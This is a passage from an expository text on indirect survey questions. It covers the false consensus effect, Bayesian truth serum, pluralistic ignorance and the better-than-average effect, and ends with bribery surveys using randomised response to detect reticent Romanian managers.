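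False consensus requires only that people who do something give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. Ross and colleagues did not claim that people always believe they are in the majority, or that they always overestimate how common their own conduct is. For example, parents who abuse their children and parents who don't might both underestimate how common abuse is, but they would still show false consensus if the abusive parents gave the higher estimate. The word "false" applies because when two groups give different average estimates of the same percentage, at least one average must be wrong.

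In another study, 320 students read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a shopper who has just praised a supermarket on camera must decide whether to let the chain use the film in a commercial. Students who would sign the release thought 75.6% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. The average gap over the four stories was 17 percentage points. On a questionnaire about traits, habits and expectations, the differences were in the predicted direction for 32 of 34 items, although many were small.

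Later work supports the basic finding. A 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect, according to *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári). In the same analysis, the effect was smaller when people judged many items and when they stated their own position before estimating that of others, according to *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994). Many Labs 2, a large project that reran well-known psychology experiments, also found the effect in 2018. FORRT's database of replications lists this as a success in its entry *The "false consensus effect"*.

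### Friends, vague questions and self-defence

Ross and colleagues proposed several causes. One is selective exposure, meaning that people mostly know others like themselves. A student willing to wear a sandwich board probably has friends who would too. Another is salience. People can remember or imagine their own choice more easily than the opposite one, and they mistake this ease for a sign that the choice is common.

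Vague questions can have the same effect. A student who reads the supermarket story has to imagine the interviewer and the setting. If he imagines a friendly interviewer, he will expect to sign and expect others to sign too. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this explanation, because it found a larger false consensus effect on items that left more room for interpretation.

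People may also have a motive to see their own conduct as common, since conduct that most people share reflects less on a person's character. In the sandwich-board study, students who refused drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had accepted than about that of someone who had refused. Students who accepted drew about equally strong conclusions about both.

The evidence for motives is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. Zubrod and colleagues report that the 1985 meta-analysis did not support the idea that people give such estimates to make themselves look better. Krueger and Clement had participants rate how socially desirable it was to agree with each of 40 statements, and the effect was unchanged after allowing for these ratings. But the statements came from a personality questionnaire and included harmless ones such as "I like poetry". Krueger and Clement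 also cite research in which threatening participants' self-esteem strengthened the effect, so motives may matter more on the embarrassing subjects that indirect questions usually address.

These causes do not all enter the formula I = wA + (1 − w)S + b at the same place. Friends and imagined details influence S, the belief about others from other sources, and not w, the weight on the respondent's own position. If b is the same for everyone, the gap between people who hold a position and people who don't is

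gap = 100w + (1 − w)(S₁ − S₀)

where S₁ is the average S of those who hold it and S₀ the average S of those who don't. Friends alone could therefore produce a gap with w at zero, as they could have done in the Kassel experiments, and a researcher who takes the whole gap as a measure of w will overestimate how far people consult themselves.

A student's estimate might also influence his choice, since he may agree to wear the board because he thinks most others would. To test this, Krueger and Clement told some participants that 20 other students had agreed to wear it, then asked what they would do themselves. Of these participants, 43% said they would agree, compared with 31% of those who made their own choice first. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so conformity may still be part of the explanation.

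### A sample of one

Ross and colleagues treated the effect as a bias. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined their data and argued that the students may have reasoned correctly. Each student knew one group member's response, their own, and someone who knows little else should take that into account.

The size of the justified gap is easy to derive. Suppose that everything else a person knows about the group is worth n observations, a of them "yes". He might literally have watched n people make the choice, or he might have a general impression that is about as informative. His own decision is one more observation. If he would do the act himself, his estimate of the share who would is

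(a + 1)/(n + 1)

and if he would not, it is

a/(n + 1)

The gap between the two estimates is 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of a. In the terms of the earlier formula, an honest estimator gives his own position a weight of c = 1/(n + 1), and his S is a/n expressed as a percentage. (The result is exact if his prior beliefs about the share follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions, and n does not have to be a whole number.)

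If n = 2 and a = 1, a person who would do the act estimates that two thirds of the group would do it, and a person who wouldn't do it estimates one third, a gap of 33 points. These are also the right answers for people who know nothing about the group and consider every percentage equally likely. Krueger and Clement explain this with an urn of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. Drawing one blue chip raises the best estimate of the share of blue chips from one half to two thirds.

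The gap shrinks quickly as knowledge grows. With n = 20 and a = 12, the estimates are 13/21 (61.9%) and 12/21 (57.1%), about 5 points apart.

By this standard, the 29-point gap in the sandwich-board study is reasonable if the students' knowledge of their peers was worth about 2.4 observations. That is plausible, since few of them can have seen anyone face such a request. The 40-point gap for the "Repent" board is larger than complete ignorance would justify, but it may not be an error. A student may believe that either nearly everyone will accept or nearly everyone will refuse, without knowing which. His own reaction is then stronger evidence than it would be if he considered every percentage equally likely.

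The questionnaire results fit this account too. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3% of students shared the expectation, while the others estimated 34.6%. The differences were small and not significant for everyday activities such as playing tennis and watching television. Students can see how often their friends play tennis, but they rarely discuss the Supreme Court, so n should be larger for tennis.

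Most people also belong to the majority on most questions, by definition. If 70% of filmgoers like an actor, that 70% would be right to guess that most others share their opinion. Krueger and Clement work through a case with four actors, two liked by 70% of people and two by 30%. If opinions about the actors are independent, 65% of people have tastes that go along with popularity, and only 8% have tastes that go against it. Someone who doesn't know which group he is in does best to assume that his tastes are common.

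Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how accurately people predict others' attitudes when they use their own as a guide. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their spouse. Overall, 65% would have predicted more accurately if they had relied more on their own attitudes. But among those who predicted consumers' attitudes, 63% relied on their own too much, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses.

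The derivation explains the difference because it assumes the person is a random member of the group. A graduate student represents graduate students well but married American consumers poorly. Survey researchers often ask about "typical consumers" and "average Americans", and Hoch found that people generalise too much from themselves to groups of this kind. This makes their estimates less accurate as predictions but more informative about the respondents themselves.

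### Do people count themselves only once?

Krueger and Clement ran three experiments to find out whether people give their own position more weight than a single observation deserves. In one, 97 students said whether they agreed with "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. A computer also showed each student the answer of another, supposedly chosen at random, and at the end they made the estimate again.

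This design removes the need to guess n. Whatever else a participant knows, her own answer and the stranger's are one observation each, so they should move her estimate equally. Participants' own answers made a difference of 21.2 points, while the stranger's answer made a difference of 9.5. When the two answers conflicted, they should have cancelled out, but participants who agreed with the statement estimated 58.9% and those who disagreed estimated 47.2%.

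When participants were asked what the stranger, another student, would estimate, their average answer was 66.0% if the stranger had agreed with the statement and 48.5% if not. They expected other people to generalise from themselves, but apparently did not correct for the same habit in their own estimates. Krueger and Clement take this as evidence against salience as an explanation, because participants took the stranger's position into account when predicting the stranger's estimate.

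Another experiment returned to the sandwich board, this time as a story. A group of 222 students estimated how many Stanford students had agreed to wear it. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, and revised the estimate each time. Those who would have agreed themselves began almost 20 points above those who would not. After 20 unanimous strangers, the estimates were 66.7% and 51.8%, so a gap of 14.9 points remained. Krueger and Clement put the justified gap at 4.55 points, the difference one answer makes when 20 of them are added to complete ignorance. (If the student's own answer is added to the 20, n is 22 and the gap is 1/23, or about 4.3 points.)

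This result could arise because people give too little weight to others' choices, rather than too much to their own. A separate group of 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, where their own preferences could not matter. After 20 blue chips in a row, they estimated 83.6%, which would have been about right after only four. The correct figure was 95.5%. If the sandwich-board group had discounted the 20 strangers' choices in the same way, n would have been about 6 and the gap would have been 14 points, even with each student's own choice counted only once.

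The stronger evidence that people treat their own position specially comes from single observations. People seem to learn almost nothing from a sample of one unless it is their own response. The median estimate stayed at 50% after one blue chip, and learning that one stranger had complied had no significant effect on the sandwich-board estimates.

In the remaining experiment, Krueger and Clement tried to remove the effect. They warned some participants about the bias, showed others the correct percentage after every estimate, and did both for another group. On all 40 personality statements, participants who agreed gave a higher average estimate than participants who disagreed, and the average gap was 12.7 points. The gap was still 9.1 points in the group that received both the warning and the feedback, and the reduction was not significant. However, the correct percentage for one statement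 was little help in estimating the next, so the feedback gave participants no strong reason to stop using their own answers as a guide. The social psychologist Brett Pelham reports that the effect also persists when people are offered large cash rewards for accuracy.

Participants were right in one respect to keep generalising from themselves, because doing so supplied nearly all the accuracy their estimates had. The correlation between estimated and actual percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of participants' own answers. But participants could not tell whether they were typical, and those with unusual answers generalised just as much as those with common ones.

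### A correlation without any disclosure

People's estimates of others' positions correlate with their own positions even when they are honestly trying to describe others, so the correlation alone cannot show that they are projecting. This also applies to the correlations in the Kassel experiments.

In principle, better information about the group should weaken false consensus more than projection, which would help tell the two apart. Krueger and Clement's results make this test less useful. Their participants kept relying on themselves as evidence after hearing about 20 other people, on a subject where they had little to hide. If a survey respondent's answer hardly changes when she learns more about the group, she may be describing herself, or she may be giving the new information too little weight.

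The less respondents know about the group, the more we can learn from the correlation about who holds a position. Suppose estimates among people with the same position are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points. If n is 2, a randomly chosen person who holds the position has about an 88% chance of giving a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. If n is 20, the chance is about 57%.

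Embarrassment also makes the link harder to measure, because most studies of false consensus ask people their positions directly. In the earlier invented population, 40% hold an unflattering view and half of them deny it. Those who hold the view, including those who deny it, give an average estimate of 79%, and everyone else gives 49%. The deniers are counted as opponents and raise the opponents' average to 56.5%, so the researcher sees a gap of 22.5 points when the real one is 30.

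### Paying people to be honest

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found another use for the same correlation. His scoring rule, Bayesian truth serum, rewards honest answers to a direct question even when nobody can check them. Each respondent answers for herself and also predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. If she gives answer k, her score is

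ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, y_j is her prediction of that share, and ȳ_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The positive number α sets how much the predictions count. The part before the plus sign raises her score if her answer is more common than people predicted. The part after it is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

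To see why this favours honesty, suppose that respondents know nothing about the group except their own position. Those who hold it predict a "yes" share of two thirds, and those who don't predict one third. Consider a woman who holds the position and expects everybody else to answer honestly. Her best guess is that two thirds will say "yes". She also knows that the other third will make lower predictions than hers. At those shares, the geometric mean of the predictions is

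(2/3)^(2/3) × (1/3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.53

so a "yes" would earn her ln(0.667/0.53), or about 0.23. The same calculation for "no" gives an actual share of 0.333 against a mean prediction of 0.42, and a score of about −0.23. Honesty looks better to her by 0.46. (The advantage grows to about 0.77 if she averages over all the shares she thinks possible instead of using her best guess.) A respondent who does not hold the position can reason in exactly the same way and will conclude that "no" pays better.

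She may still lose. If only 40% turn out to hold the position, "yes" earns −0.09 and "no" earns 0.17. But she could not have known this when she answered, and her own position was a reason to expect the opposite.

The rule works only because people's positions influence their beliefs about others. If they didn't, people who hold the position and people who don't would expect the same score for each answer, so honesty couldn't look like the best choice to both groups. Prelec's proof also assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. It makes honesty the best policy only for someone who expects others to be honest. Real respondents don't meet these conditions exactly, but the scolding experiment suggests they expect other people's predictions to depend on those people's own positions, as the woman in the example has to assume.

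In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists about conduct that falls short of fraud but can make results misleading. The Association for Psychological Science's *“The Steroids of Scientific Competition”* lists some of the practices, including leaving out some of the variables a study measured and presenting an unexpected finding as if the researcher had predicted it. The researchers told some respondents that answers scored as more truthful under Prelec's rule would earn a larger donation to a charity of the respondent's choice.

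John and colleagues report that the incentive increased admissions, and more so for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, because people have more reason to hide such practices. The scoring rule itself may not have caused the increase. Few respondents can have worked out how it rewarded honesty, so most had to take the researchers' word that it did. Being told this may have been enough to make some of them more candid.

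The survey also asked psychologists to estimate how many of their colleagues had used each practice, and how many of those would admit it. John and colleagues then compared three figures for each practice: the share who admitted it, the average estimate of how many had done it, and the share who admitted it divided by the estimated rate of admission among those who had done it. If 60% admit a practice and respondents think two thirds of those who did it would say so, the last figure is 90%. For some practices it approached 100%, and John and colleagues suggested that these practices might be the norm in the field.

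Only the share who admitted a practice does not depend on beliefs about other psychologists. The average estimate comes from an ordinary indirect question and has the same problems. Dividing by estimated honesty adds another belief about colleagues, and the result is too high if respondents underestimate how many would confess. In the example, if respondents had thought that only 60% of the guilty would confess when two thirds actually did, the result would have been 100% instead of 90%.

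Later surveys also produced very different numbers. Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) surveyed German psychologists with reworded questions and a different definition of prevalence, and found a prevalence below 10% for leaving out measured variables. When Agnoli and colleagues (2017) repeated the original survey in Italy, 47.9% of respondents admitted to leaving out variables.

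## Stereotypes and the lower view people take of others

A psychologist who has never left a variable out of a paper can still have an opinion about how many colleagues do, based on gossip, journal articles and news of research scandals. Such beliefs are the S in the formula I = wA + (1 − w)S + b. When w is 0.3, S has 70% of the weight, so the accuracy of the average answer depends mainly on where S comes from and how wrong it is.

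### What people go on

S comes partly from what people see others do. Respondents in the farm-animal survey could have judged the average American by how much cheap meat supermarkets sell. Sales are good evidence of what people buy but weaker evidence of what they value, since a shopper may care about animals but be unable to afford more expensive meat. A respondent who overlooks this will overestimate how many people put price first.

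People get much of their impression of groups they seldom meet from the media. In *Misperceptions About Others*, a review of surveys and field studies, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) cite research on estimates of the share of immigrants in the population. People who overestimated it outnumbered those who underestimated it by three to one in Europe and by more than 11 to one in the United States. Bursztyn and Yang name slanted media as one possible cause of such lopsided errors. Another possible cause is that people exaggerate whatever sets a group apart. If 10% of one party's voters are atheists, compared with 2% of the other's, people may think of atheism as typical of the first party, though it is rare in both, and guess that far more than 10% of its voters are atheists.

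People also rely on general theories of human motives. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures hold that self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful cause of behaviour. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, calls this belief a widely accepted folk theory that passes for science. Miller and Ratner (1998) found that people overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. Someone who makes this mistake will be too pessimistic about others mainly when doing the right thing brings them no reward, as is the case for many of the subjects that indirect questions cover.

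Miller adds that the norm leads people to act and speak as though they cared more about material self-interest than they do. A man who gives to charity out of sympathy may tell his friends that he does it for the tax deduction, which gives them what looks like first-hand evidence that people are selfish. Where selfishness sounds sensible and generosity sounds naive, desirability bias may therefore make people seem more selfish in their direct answers than they are.

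### Better than average

People tend to believe that they are fairer, more virtuous and better at driving than their peers, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. A meta-analysis by Zell et al. (2020), *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, found that the effect was larger when participants compared themselves with the average person in a single rating than when they rated themselves and the average person separately. It was also larger among European Americans than among East Asians. The effect correlated at 0.34 with self-esteem, so some of it probably reflects people's high opinion of themselves rather than a low opinion of others.

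People do not always rate others below themselves. Moore and Small (2007) found that people believe they are above average on easy tasks but below average on difficult ones. They attribute this to people knowing more about themselves than about others, which can produce both errors without any vanity or cynicism. Suppose students expect an average score of 70 on any quiz, and estimate the class average as halfway between 70 and their own score. If everyone scores 90 on an easy quiz, each student will guess that the others averaged 80 and think they did better. If everyone scores 30 on a hard quiz, each will guess that the others averaged 50 and think they did worse.

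Many of the virtues in surveys resemble the easy quiz because most people have them. Few students steal from their roommates, for example. If students report their own behavior honestly but are less certain about everyone else's, the direct answers will look better than the indirect ones even if nobody lies. Moore and Small also found that accurate information about others weakened the effect, while accurate information about oneself strengthened it. A respondent may therefore show a larger gap because she knows her own habits well, not because she is hiding something.

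### Daffodils, votes and spilled jigsaw pieces

If people think they are better than others, they may be too kind to themselves or too harsh on everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked which it is. They collected predictions of both kinds and compared them with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these figures:

| Behaviour | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | Actual |
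|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for the American Cancer Society | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

(In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.) In all three cases, the students' predictions about others were much closer to the actual rate than their predictions about themselves. The students took a lower view of their peers than of themselves, but still slightly overestimated their peers each time.

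These figures seem to favour indirect questions, since a charity deciding how many daffodils to order would have done better to ask students about other students than about themselves. However, the students may have reached 56% in several ways. They did not yet know what they would do, so if they drew on themselves at all, they must have used their own predictions, which averaged 83%. If they gave those predictions no weight, S was 56%, which is 13 points too high. With a weight of 0.3, S was about 44%, almost exactly right. With a weight of 0.5, S was only 29%, so the students were too cynical about others, and their flattering view of themselves offset this. The averages fit all three explanations equally well, but the explanations differ greatly in how much they imply an answer reveals about the student who gave it.

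In the simplest case, every student predicts that 56% of the others will buy a daffodil. The average error is 13 points, compared with 40 for the self-predictions, but the answers can't be used to tell who will buy one. The self-predictions might still be useful for that. If all the buyers came from the 83% who said they would buy, about half of that group bought a daffodil and none of the others did. Predictions about others can therefore have better group accuracy than self-predictions while having no individual accuracy.

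Dunning argues that predictions about others can be as accurate as self-predictions for individuals too. In one of the voting studies, students' predictions of their own voting correlated at 0.51 with what they did. Other students, given only five pieces of information about a person's view of the election, predicted that person's voting nearly as well (0.48). However, these students knew something about the particular person they were predicting, and their forecasts were informative about that person rather than about themselves. A respondent who answers for "most people" is given no information about any individual, and the researcher wants to learn about the respondent.

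Dunning's explanation is that people see how circumstances constrain others but believe that their own intentions will decide their own behavior. In one experiment, students predicted whether they and other students would help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at roughly 90%, whether alone or in a group of three, but predicted that other students' rate of helping would fall from 72% alone to 50% in the group. When the researchers staged the accident, the rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students had predicted the group's influence on others quite well, although they overestimated how often others would help by more than 20 points in both situations.

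This kind of error affects forecasts more than reports. A student who says she will buy a daffodil may sincerely intend to and then forget her purse. A shopper who is asked which chicken she bought yesterday is not predicting anything, so an overly flattering answer is more likely to come from embarrassment, self-deception or poor memory. Epley and Dunning's results therefore support indirect questions about future behaviour better than those about attitudes or past conduct.

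The size of the error also depends on culture. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists*, found that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they and other children would give away. A week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, and children from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups were right about their peers, but a survey that compared the two countries would show a larger gap between direct and indirect answers among the British children.

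### When the picture of others is wrong

Beliefs about others were nearly right in the charity study, but on other subjects a whole group can be wrong about itself. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately disagree with a norm but think most others accept it. This can arise because people see what others do but not the doubts they have while doing it. The standard example comes from Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of drinking on campus. As Dunning describes it, students had reservations about excessive drinking but did not recognise that others shared them, so they went along with the crowd.

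The Prentice and Miller result is a problem for indirect questioning. These students privately dislike heavy drinking, but their public behaviour has misled them about one another. A researcher who asks them how comfortable the average student is with heavy drinking, and treats their answers as their own views, will wrongly conclude that they privately like it and are too embarrassed to say so.

Economists found a similar error in Saudi Arabia, where a married woman usually needs her husband's approval to take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but substantially underestimated how many similar men did, even among their own neighbours. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*,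 the sample consisted of 500 married men, and fewer than 15% of Saudi women over 15 were in the labour market in 2017. With so few women at work, a man had some reason to think that other husbands objected.

As in the farm-animal survey, people gave the approved answer for themselves and attributed a less approved one to others. Lusk and Norwood took that pattern as a sign that the direct answers were too flattering, whereas Bursztyn and colleagues took the direct answers as true and the beliefs about others as mistaken. Bursztyn and colleagues had evidence beyond the gap between two averages. When they told randomly chosen men the actual level of support, those men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs, even though they had to give something up to do so. They also report that, months later, these men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside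 the home.

These effects show that the men really held the mistaken belief and that it influenced what they did. They don't prove that every man's direct answer was honest, since a man who opposed women working might also have given in once he thought others approved. A later survey of male and female students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimate. But it found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family, so even closely related questions can produce different errors.

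Bursztyn and Yang tried to measure how common such errors are. They collected 81 papers containing 434 beliefs about others and more than a million observations, and used 53 of the papers in their main analysis. They counted a belief as correct if it lay within half a standard deviation of the truth. By this measure, only 20% of the beliefs were correct for most respondents, and more than 30% were wrong for over three quarters of respondents.

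The measure is strict, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. If the standard deviation is that of the respondents' own estimates, only about 38% would count as correct even if the estimates followed a bell curve centred on the truth. The review's figures on asymmetry are better evidence, because random errors should fall about equally on both sides of the truth. The actual errors did so in only about 10% of cases. In about 80% of cases, one side had at least 1.5 times as many people as the other, and in almost half it had more than 2.5 times as many.

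Bursztyn and Yang acknowledge that studies that find misperceptions may be easier to publish. They also note that, for opinions, the "truth" is usually what respondents say about themselves. On stigmatized subjects, answers about others may be closer to the truth than answers about oneself, and some of what the review counts as misperception would then be desirability bias in the direct answers. Several of the studies checked for this and did not find it to be a major concern, but a study of social distancing during COVID-19 found that it was.

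### Friends, strangers and a student called LB

A researcher's choice of reference group also determines which beliefs respondents will draw on. Bursztyn and Yang compared beliefs about people's own group with beliefs about an opposing one, mostly in studies of Democrats and Republicans. Beliefs about people's own group were more accurate, varied less from person to person and were less lopsided. People's own positions correlated positively with their beliefs about their own group and negatively with their beliefs about the other.

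If the negative correlation holds outside politics, it is a serious problem for questions about outsiders. Fisher's out-group test suggested that respondents find it safer to attribute a fault to people unlike themselves. But if people who hold a view tend to think that outsiders reject it, a high estimate for outsiders suggests that the respondent does not hold the view, and a researcher who assumed projection would conclude the opposite.

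The correlations could arise even if nobody consulted their own position. Suppose a study pools both parties, and most Democrats favour a policy while most Republicans oppose it. Respondents who favour it are then mostly Democrats, who can correctly say that their own party favours it and the other party doesn't. Accurate knowledge alone would produce a positive correlation for people's own party and a negative one for the other.

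Friends are a special case, because people often know what their friends think and tend to resemble them. Suppose that 40% of a population hold a view. Among the friends of those who hold it, 55% hold it too, compared with 30% among the friends of everyone else. If all respondents simply count their friends correctly, the average answer is

0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 + 18 = 40

The average is exactly right. The answers also differ by 25 points between those who hold the view and those who do not, even with w at zero. This makes friends a useful reference group for subjects people discuss openly. Asking about friends helps much less with embarrassing conduct, which people also hide from their friends. The Saudi men's mistake about their neighbours shows that living close together does not ensure that people know each other's views.

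Respondents are less embarrassed answering for "the average citizen" than for "people like you", but they have to rely more on the news and on their beliefs about human nature.

People's estimates of others also depend on whether the question is about one person or many. Critcher and Dunning, in *Predicting Persons’ Versus a Person’s Goodness*, asked 91 Yale undergraduates about academic honesty in a large group of students. Some estimated what percentage of the group had been honest, and their answers averaged 48%. Others estimated how likely it was that a randomly selected student with the initials LB had been honest, and their answers averaged 62%. The two questions should have the same answer, because the chance that a random student is honest equals the share of honest students.

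In a further study, 307 Cornell students predicted ten kinds of behaviour. For five good deeds, such as giving up a bus seat to an elderly person, they predicted an average of 36% for a random individual and 28% for the student body. For five bad deeds, such as copying in an exam, the averages were 26% and 23%, which did not differ significantly. Critcher and Dunning argue that people think of conscience when they imagine an individual and of social pressure when they imagine a crowd. In their account, people believe that conscience matters more than social pressure for good deeds, but that both restrain bad deeds equally.

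A survey researcher could therefore shift an indirect answer by 14 points if they changed "what percentage of students" to "a randomly selected student", without learning anything more about the respondents. The Kassel experiments also asked about one person, "a typical German consumer", though a typical person is not quite the same as a random one.

In another study, Critcher and Dunning asked 126 Cornell students whether others would agree to write an essay in favour of cutting university services for students with special needs. The students' own opposition to the cuts did not predict their estimates, which is a rare result for an indirect question. But nearly all of them strongly opposed the cuts, and so little variation in their views would make a link hard to detect. A person can also oppose a policy and still agree to write an essay supporting it when an experimenter asks.

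### Asking about others first

A researcher can keep the direct question but ask about other people first. *Leveraging Projection to Increase the Predictive Validity of Self-Reports* (Raghubir, 2015), a conference abstract, reports three field experiments that tested this with 957, 789 and 1,095 participants at an international marathon. Before the race, runners rated how much they were motivated by fitness and by a wish to impress others, which is more embarrassing to admit. They also rated another runner's motives, either before or after their own.

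In all three experiments, runners attributed nobler motives to themselves than to the other runner. When they described themselves first, they rated fitness above the wish to impress by 1.00 to 1.27 points more for themselves than for the other runner. When they described the other runner first, this difference fell to 0.38 to 0.80 points, because they claimed less noble motives for themselves and credited the other runner with nobler ones.

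The order also affected how people judged the other runner. People who judged the average runner first saw him as more similar to themselves and said they relied more on themselves when judging him. This agrees with the finding that the false consensus effect is smaller when people state their own position first. In the third experiment, asking about others first made no significant difference when the other runner was described as similar to the respondent, presumably because the similarity was already obvious.

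To find out which answers were more accurate, Raghubir contacted runners again after the race and asked how important things like the finisher's medal and T-shirt were to them. Runners' statements about their own motives explained 9% of the variation in these ratings if they had described the other runner first, and 6% if they had described themselves first. Their statements about the other runner explained 3% and 2%, respectively. The direct answers predicted the ratings better than the indirect ones in either order, which is the opposite of what Fisher found for purchase intentions.

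However, all these percentages are small, and Raghubir reports no test of whether 9% is reliably more than 6%. The later ratings are also self-reports, so a runner who doesn't want to admit that he runs for admiration may also play down his medal, which would make his direct answers look more accurate than they are.

The change in the direct answers could also be a new error instead of a correction. In the invented population from earlier, 40% hold an unflattering view, 20% admit it and the average estimate for others is 61%. If asking about others first moves the direct figure a quarter of the way toward the indirect one, it rises to about 30%, which is closer to the truth. But if everybody had answered honestly from the start, the same shift would raise a correct 40% to about 45%. The researcher would see the gap between the direct and indirect figures shrink in both cases.

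In a fourth experiment, 230 online participants gave their reasons for buying luxury brands, with similar results. Raghubir found that self-deceptive needs for social approval, rather than impression management, drove the effects. If that is right, the method may have an advantage over an ordinary indirect question, because thinking about other people first may make respondents a little more honest with themselves, which a promise of privacy cannot do.

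## When respondents see through the question: evidence from bribery surveys

A manager who admits to bribing an official may be confessing to a crime, so business surveys often avoid asking what the manager's own firm pays. In the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which cover private firms in mostly low- and middle-income countries, the interviewer first remarks that firms sometimes have to make informal payments to officials to "get things done", then asks what percentage of annual sales "establishments like this one" pay for this purpose. In *Estimating How Firm Characteristics Affect Corruption Using Enterprise Survey Data*, the economist George Clarke (2024) explains that managers can answer this without admitting to anything illegal, which might encourage them to tell the truth.

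Researchers mostly treat the answers as reports on the manager's own firm. Clarke does too, to keep the exposition simple, although he says researchers cannot know whether managers have their own firm or others in mind. When he writes that exporters pay higher bribes, the data show only that exporters' managers report higher bribes for firms like theirs.

Of the 131,476 firms in Clarke's data that answered the question, 85% said that firms like theirs pay nothing. Taken literally, this means that no similar firms pay, since a manager who thinks that even one competitor in ten does should give a figure above zero. Some managers may round a small average down to nothing, but many of the 85% were probably either describing their own firm or unwilling to say what they thought of others. Respondents in the farm-animal survey showed no such reluctance when they said that the average American puts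 low meat prices first.

### Stephenson's dilemma

The law professor Matthew Stephenson described a dilemma for these surveys in a 2017 Global Anticorruption Blog post, *Can Indirect Questioning Induce Honest Responses on Bribery Experience Surveys?* If a manager takes the question literally and answers honestly, she reports her perception of the industry, and researchers ask about experience partly because they distrust perceptions. If she realises that the interviewer wants to know about her own firm and will interpret her answer that way, she has the same reason to conceal bribes as she would if asked directly.

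In the formula I = wA + (1 − w)S + b, a literal answer has a low w and consists mostly of S, her belief about other firms. If she sees through the question, w is 1, but the leftover bias b grows until it equals d, the bias in a direct answer. Then

I = A + d = D

and the indirect question gives exactly what the direct one would have given. For the method to work as its founders hoped, respondents must have their own firm in mind but not expect the interviewer to notice.

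One reply is that a manager may see through the question and still find it easier to answer, because she can claim that she was talking about the industry. Stephenson grants that respondents may instinctively think about this deniability, even though nobody will hold them accountable for their answers. Deniability should protect a manager who worries about prosecution, since a remark about other firms proves nothing against her own. It should help less if she worries that the interviewer will think badly of her, because he can still draw his own conclusions.

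### Too many tails

Randomised response, in which chance decides some of the answers, gives respondents much stronger deniability than the words "firms like yours". Some people still do not trust it, and Azfar and Murrell (2009), in *Identifying Reticent Respondents*, used this distrust to find them. They call respondents reticent, whether guilty or not, if they sometimes knowingly give false answers when the truth could suggest that they might have done something sensitive.

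Azfar and Murrell's survey covered 514 Romanian businesses in 2004. At the end of each interview, the interviewer handed the manager a coin and read out ten questions. Seven were about sensitive acts, such as underpaying taxes or unfairly dismissing an employee. The other three were about milder acts, such as using the office telephone for personal business, so that a reticent manager could occasionally say "yes" without doing so on the sensitive questions. Before each answer, the manager tossed the coin privately. He was to say "yes" if it came up heads or if he had ever done the act, and "no" otherwise.

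A candid manager who had done none of the seven acts would answer "no" to all of them only after seven tails in a row, which has a 1 in 128 (0.8%) chance. One who had done any of them would have to answer "yes" at least once. If every manager had been candid, about four at most should have answered "no" to all seven, but 51 did.

| Number of "yes" answers | Expected if all were innocent and candid | Romanian managers |
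|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| 1 or 2 | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 54.7% | 41.3% |
| 5 or more | 22.7% | 23.0% |

(The 10.5% includes three managers who refused to answer these questions, whom Azfar and Murrell also classed as reticent.)

Seven noes reveal only the most consistent liars. To estimate how many others there were, Azfar and Murrell used the question about deliberately withholding what was due to suppliers or clients, to which 42% said "yes". If g is the share of managers who had done this and r is the share who are reticent and say "no" regardless, the share of "yes" answers should be

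(0.5 + 0.5g)(1 − r)

In an earlier survey, 58% of Romanian businesses had been defendants in a commercial court within the past year. Azfar and Murrell took half of that, 29%, as a cautious value for g, which makes r about 35%. If g were 58%, r would be 47%, and if nobody had ever cheated a supplier or client, r would still be 16%. They call the 35% a "guesstimate", but even 16% would mean that many managers were not following the instructions.

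Next they corrected the bribery figures. The reticent managers they had identified admitted to an informal payment in 3.7% of cases, compared with 15.4% for everyone else. If 35 managers in every 100 are reticent and the coin questions reveal 10 of them, the other 90 still include 25 who are reticent. Assuming that these 25 also admit to payments only 3.7% of the time, the admission rate among the 65 candid managers must be

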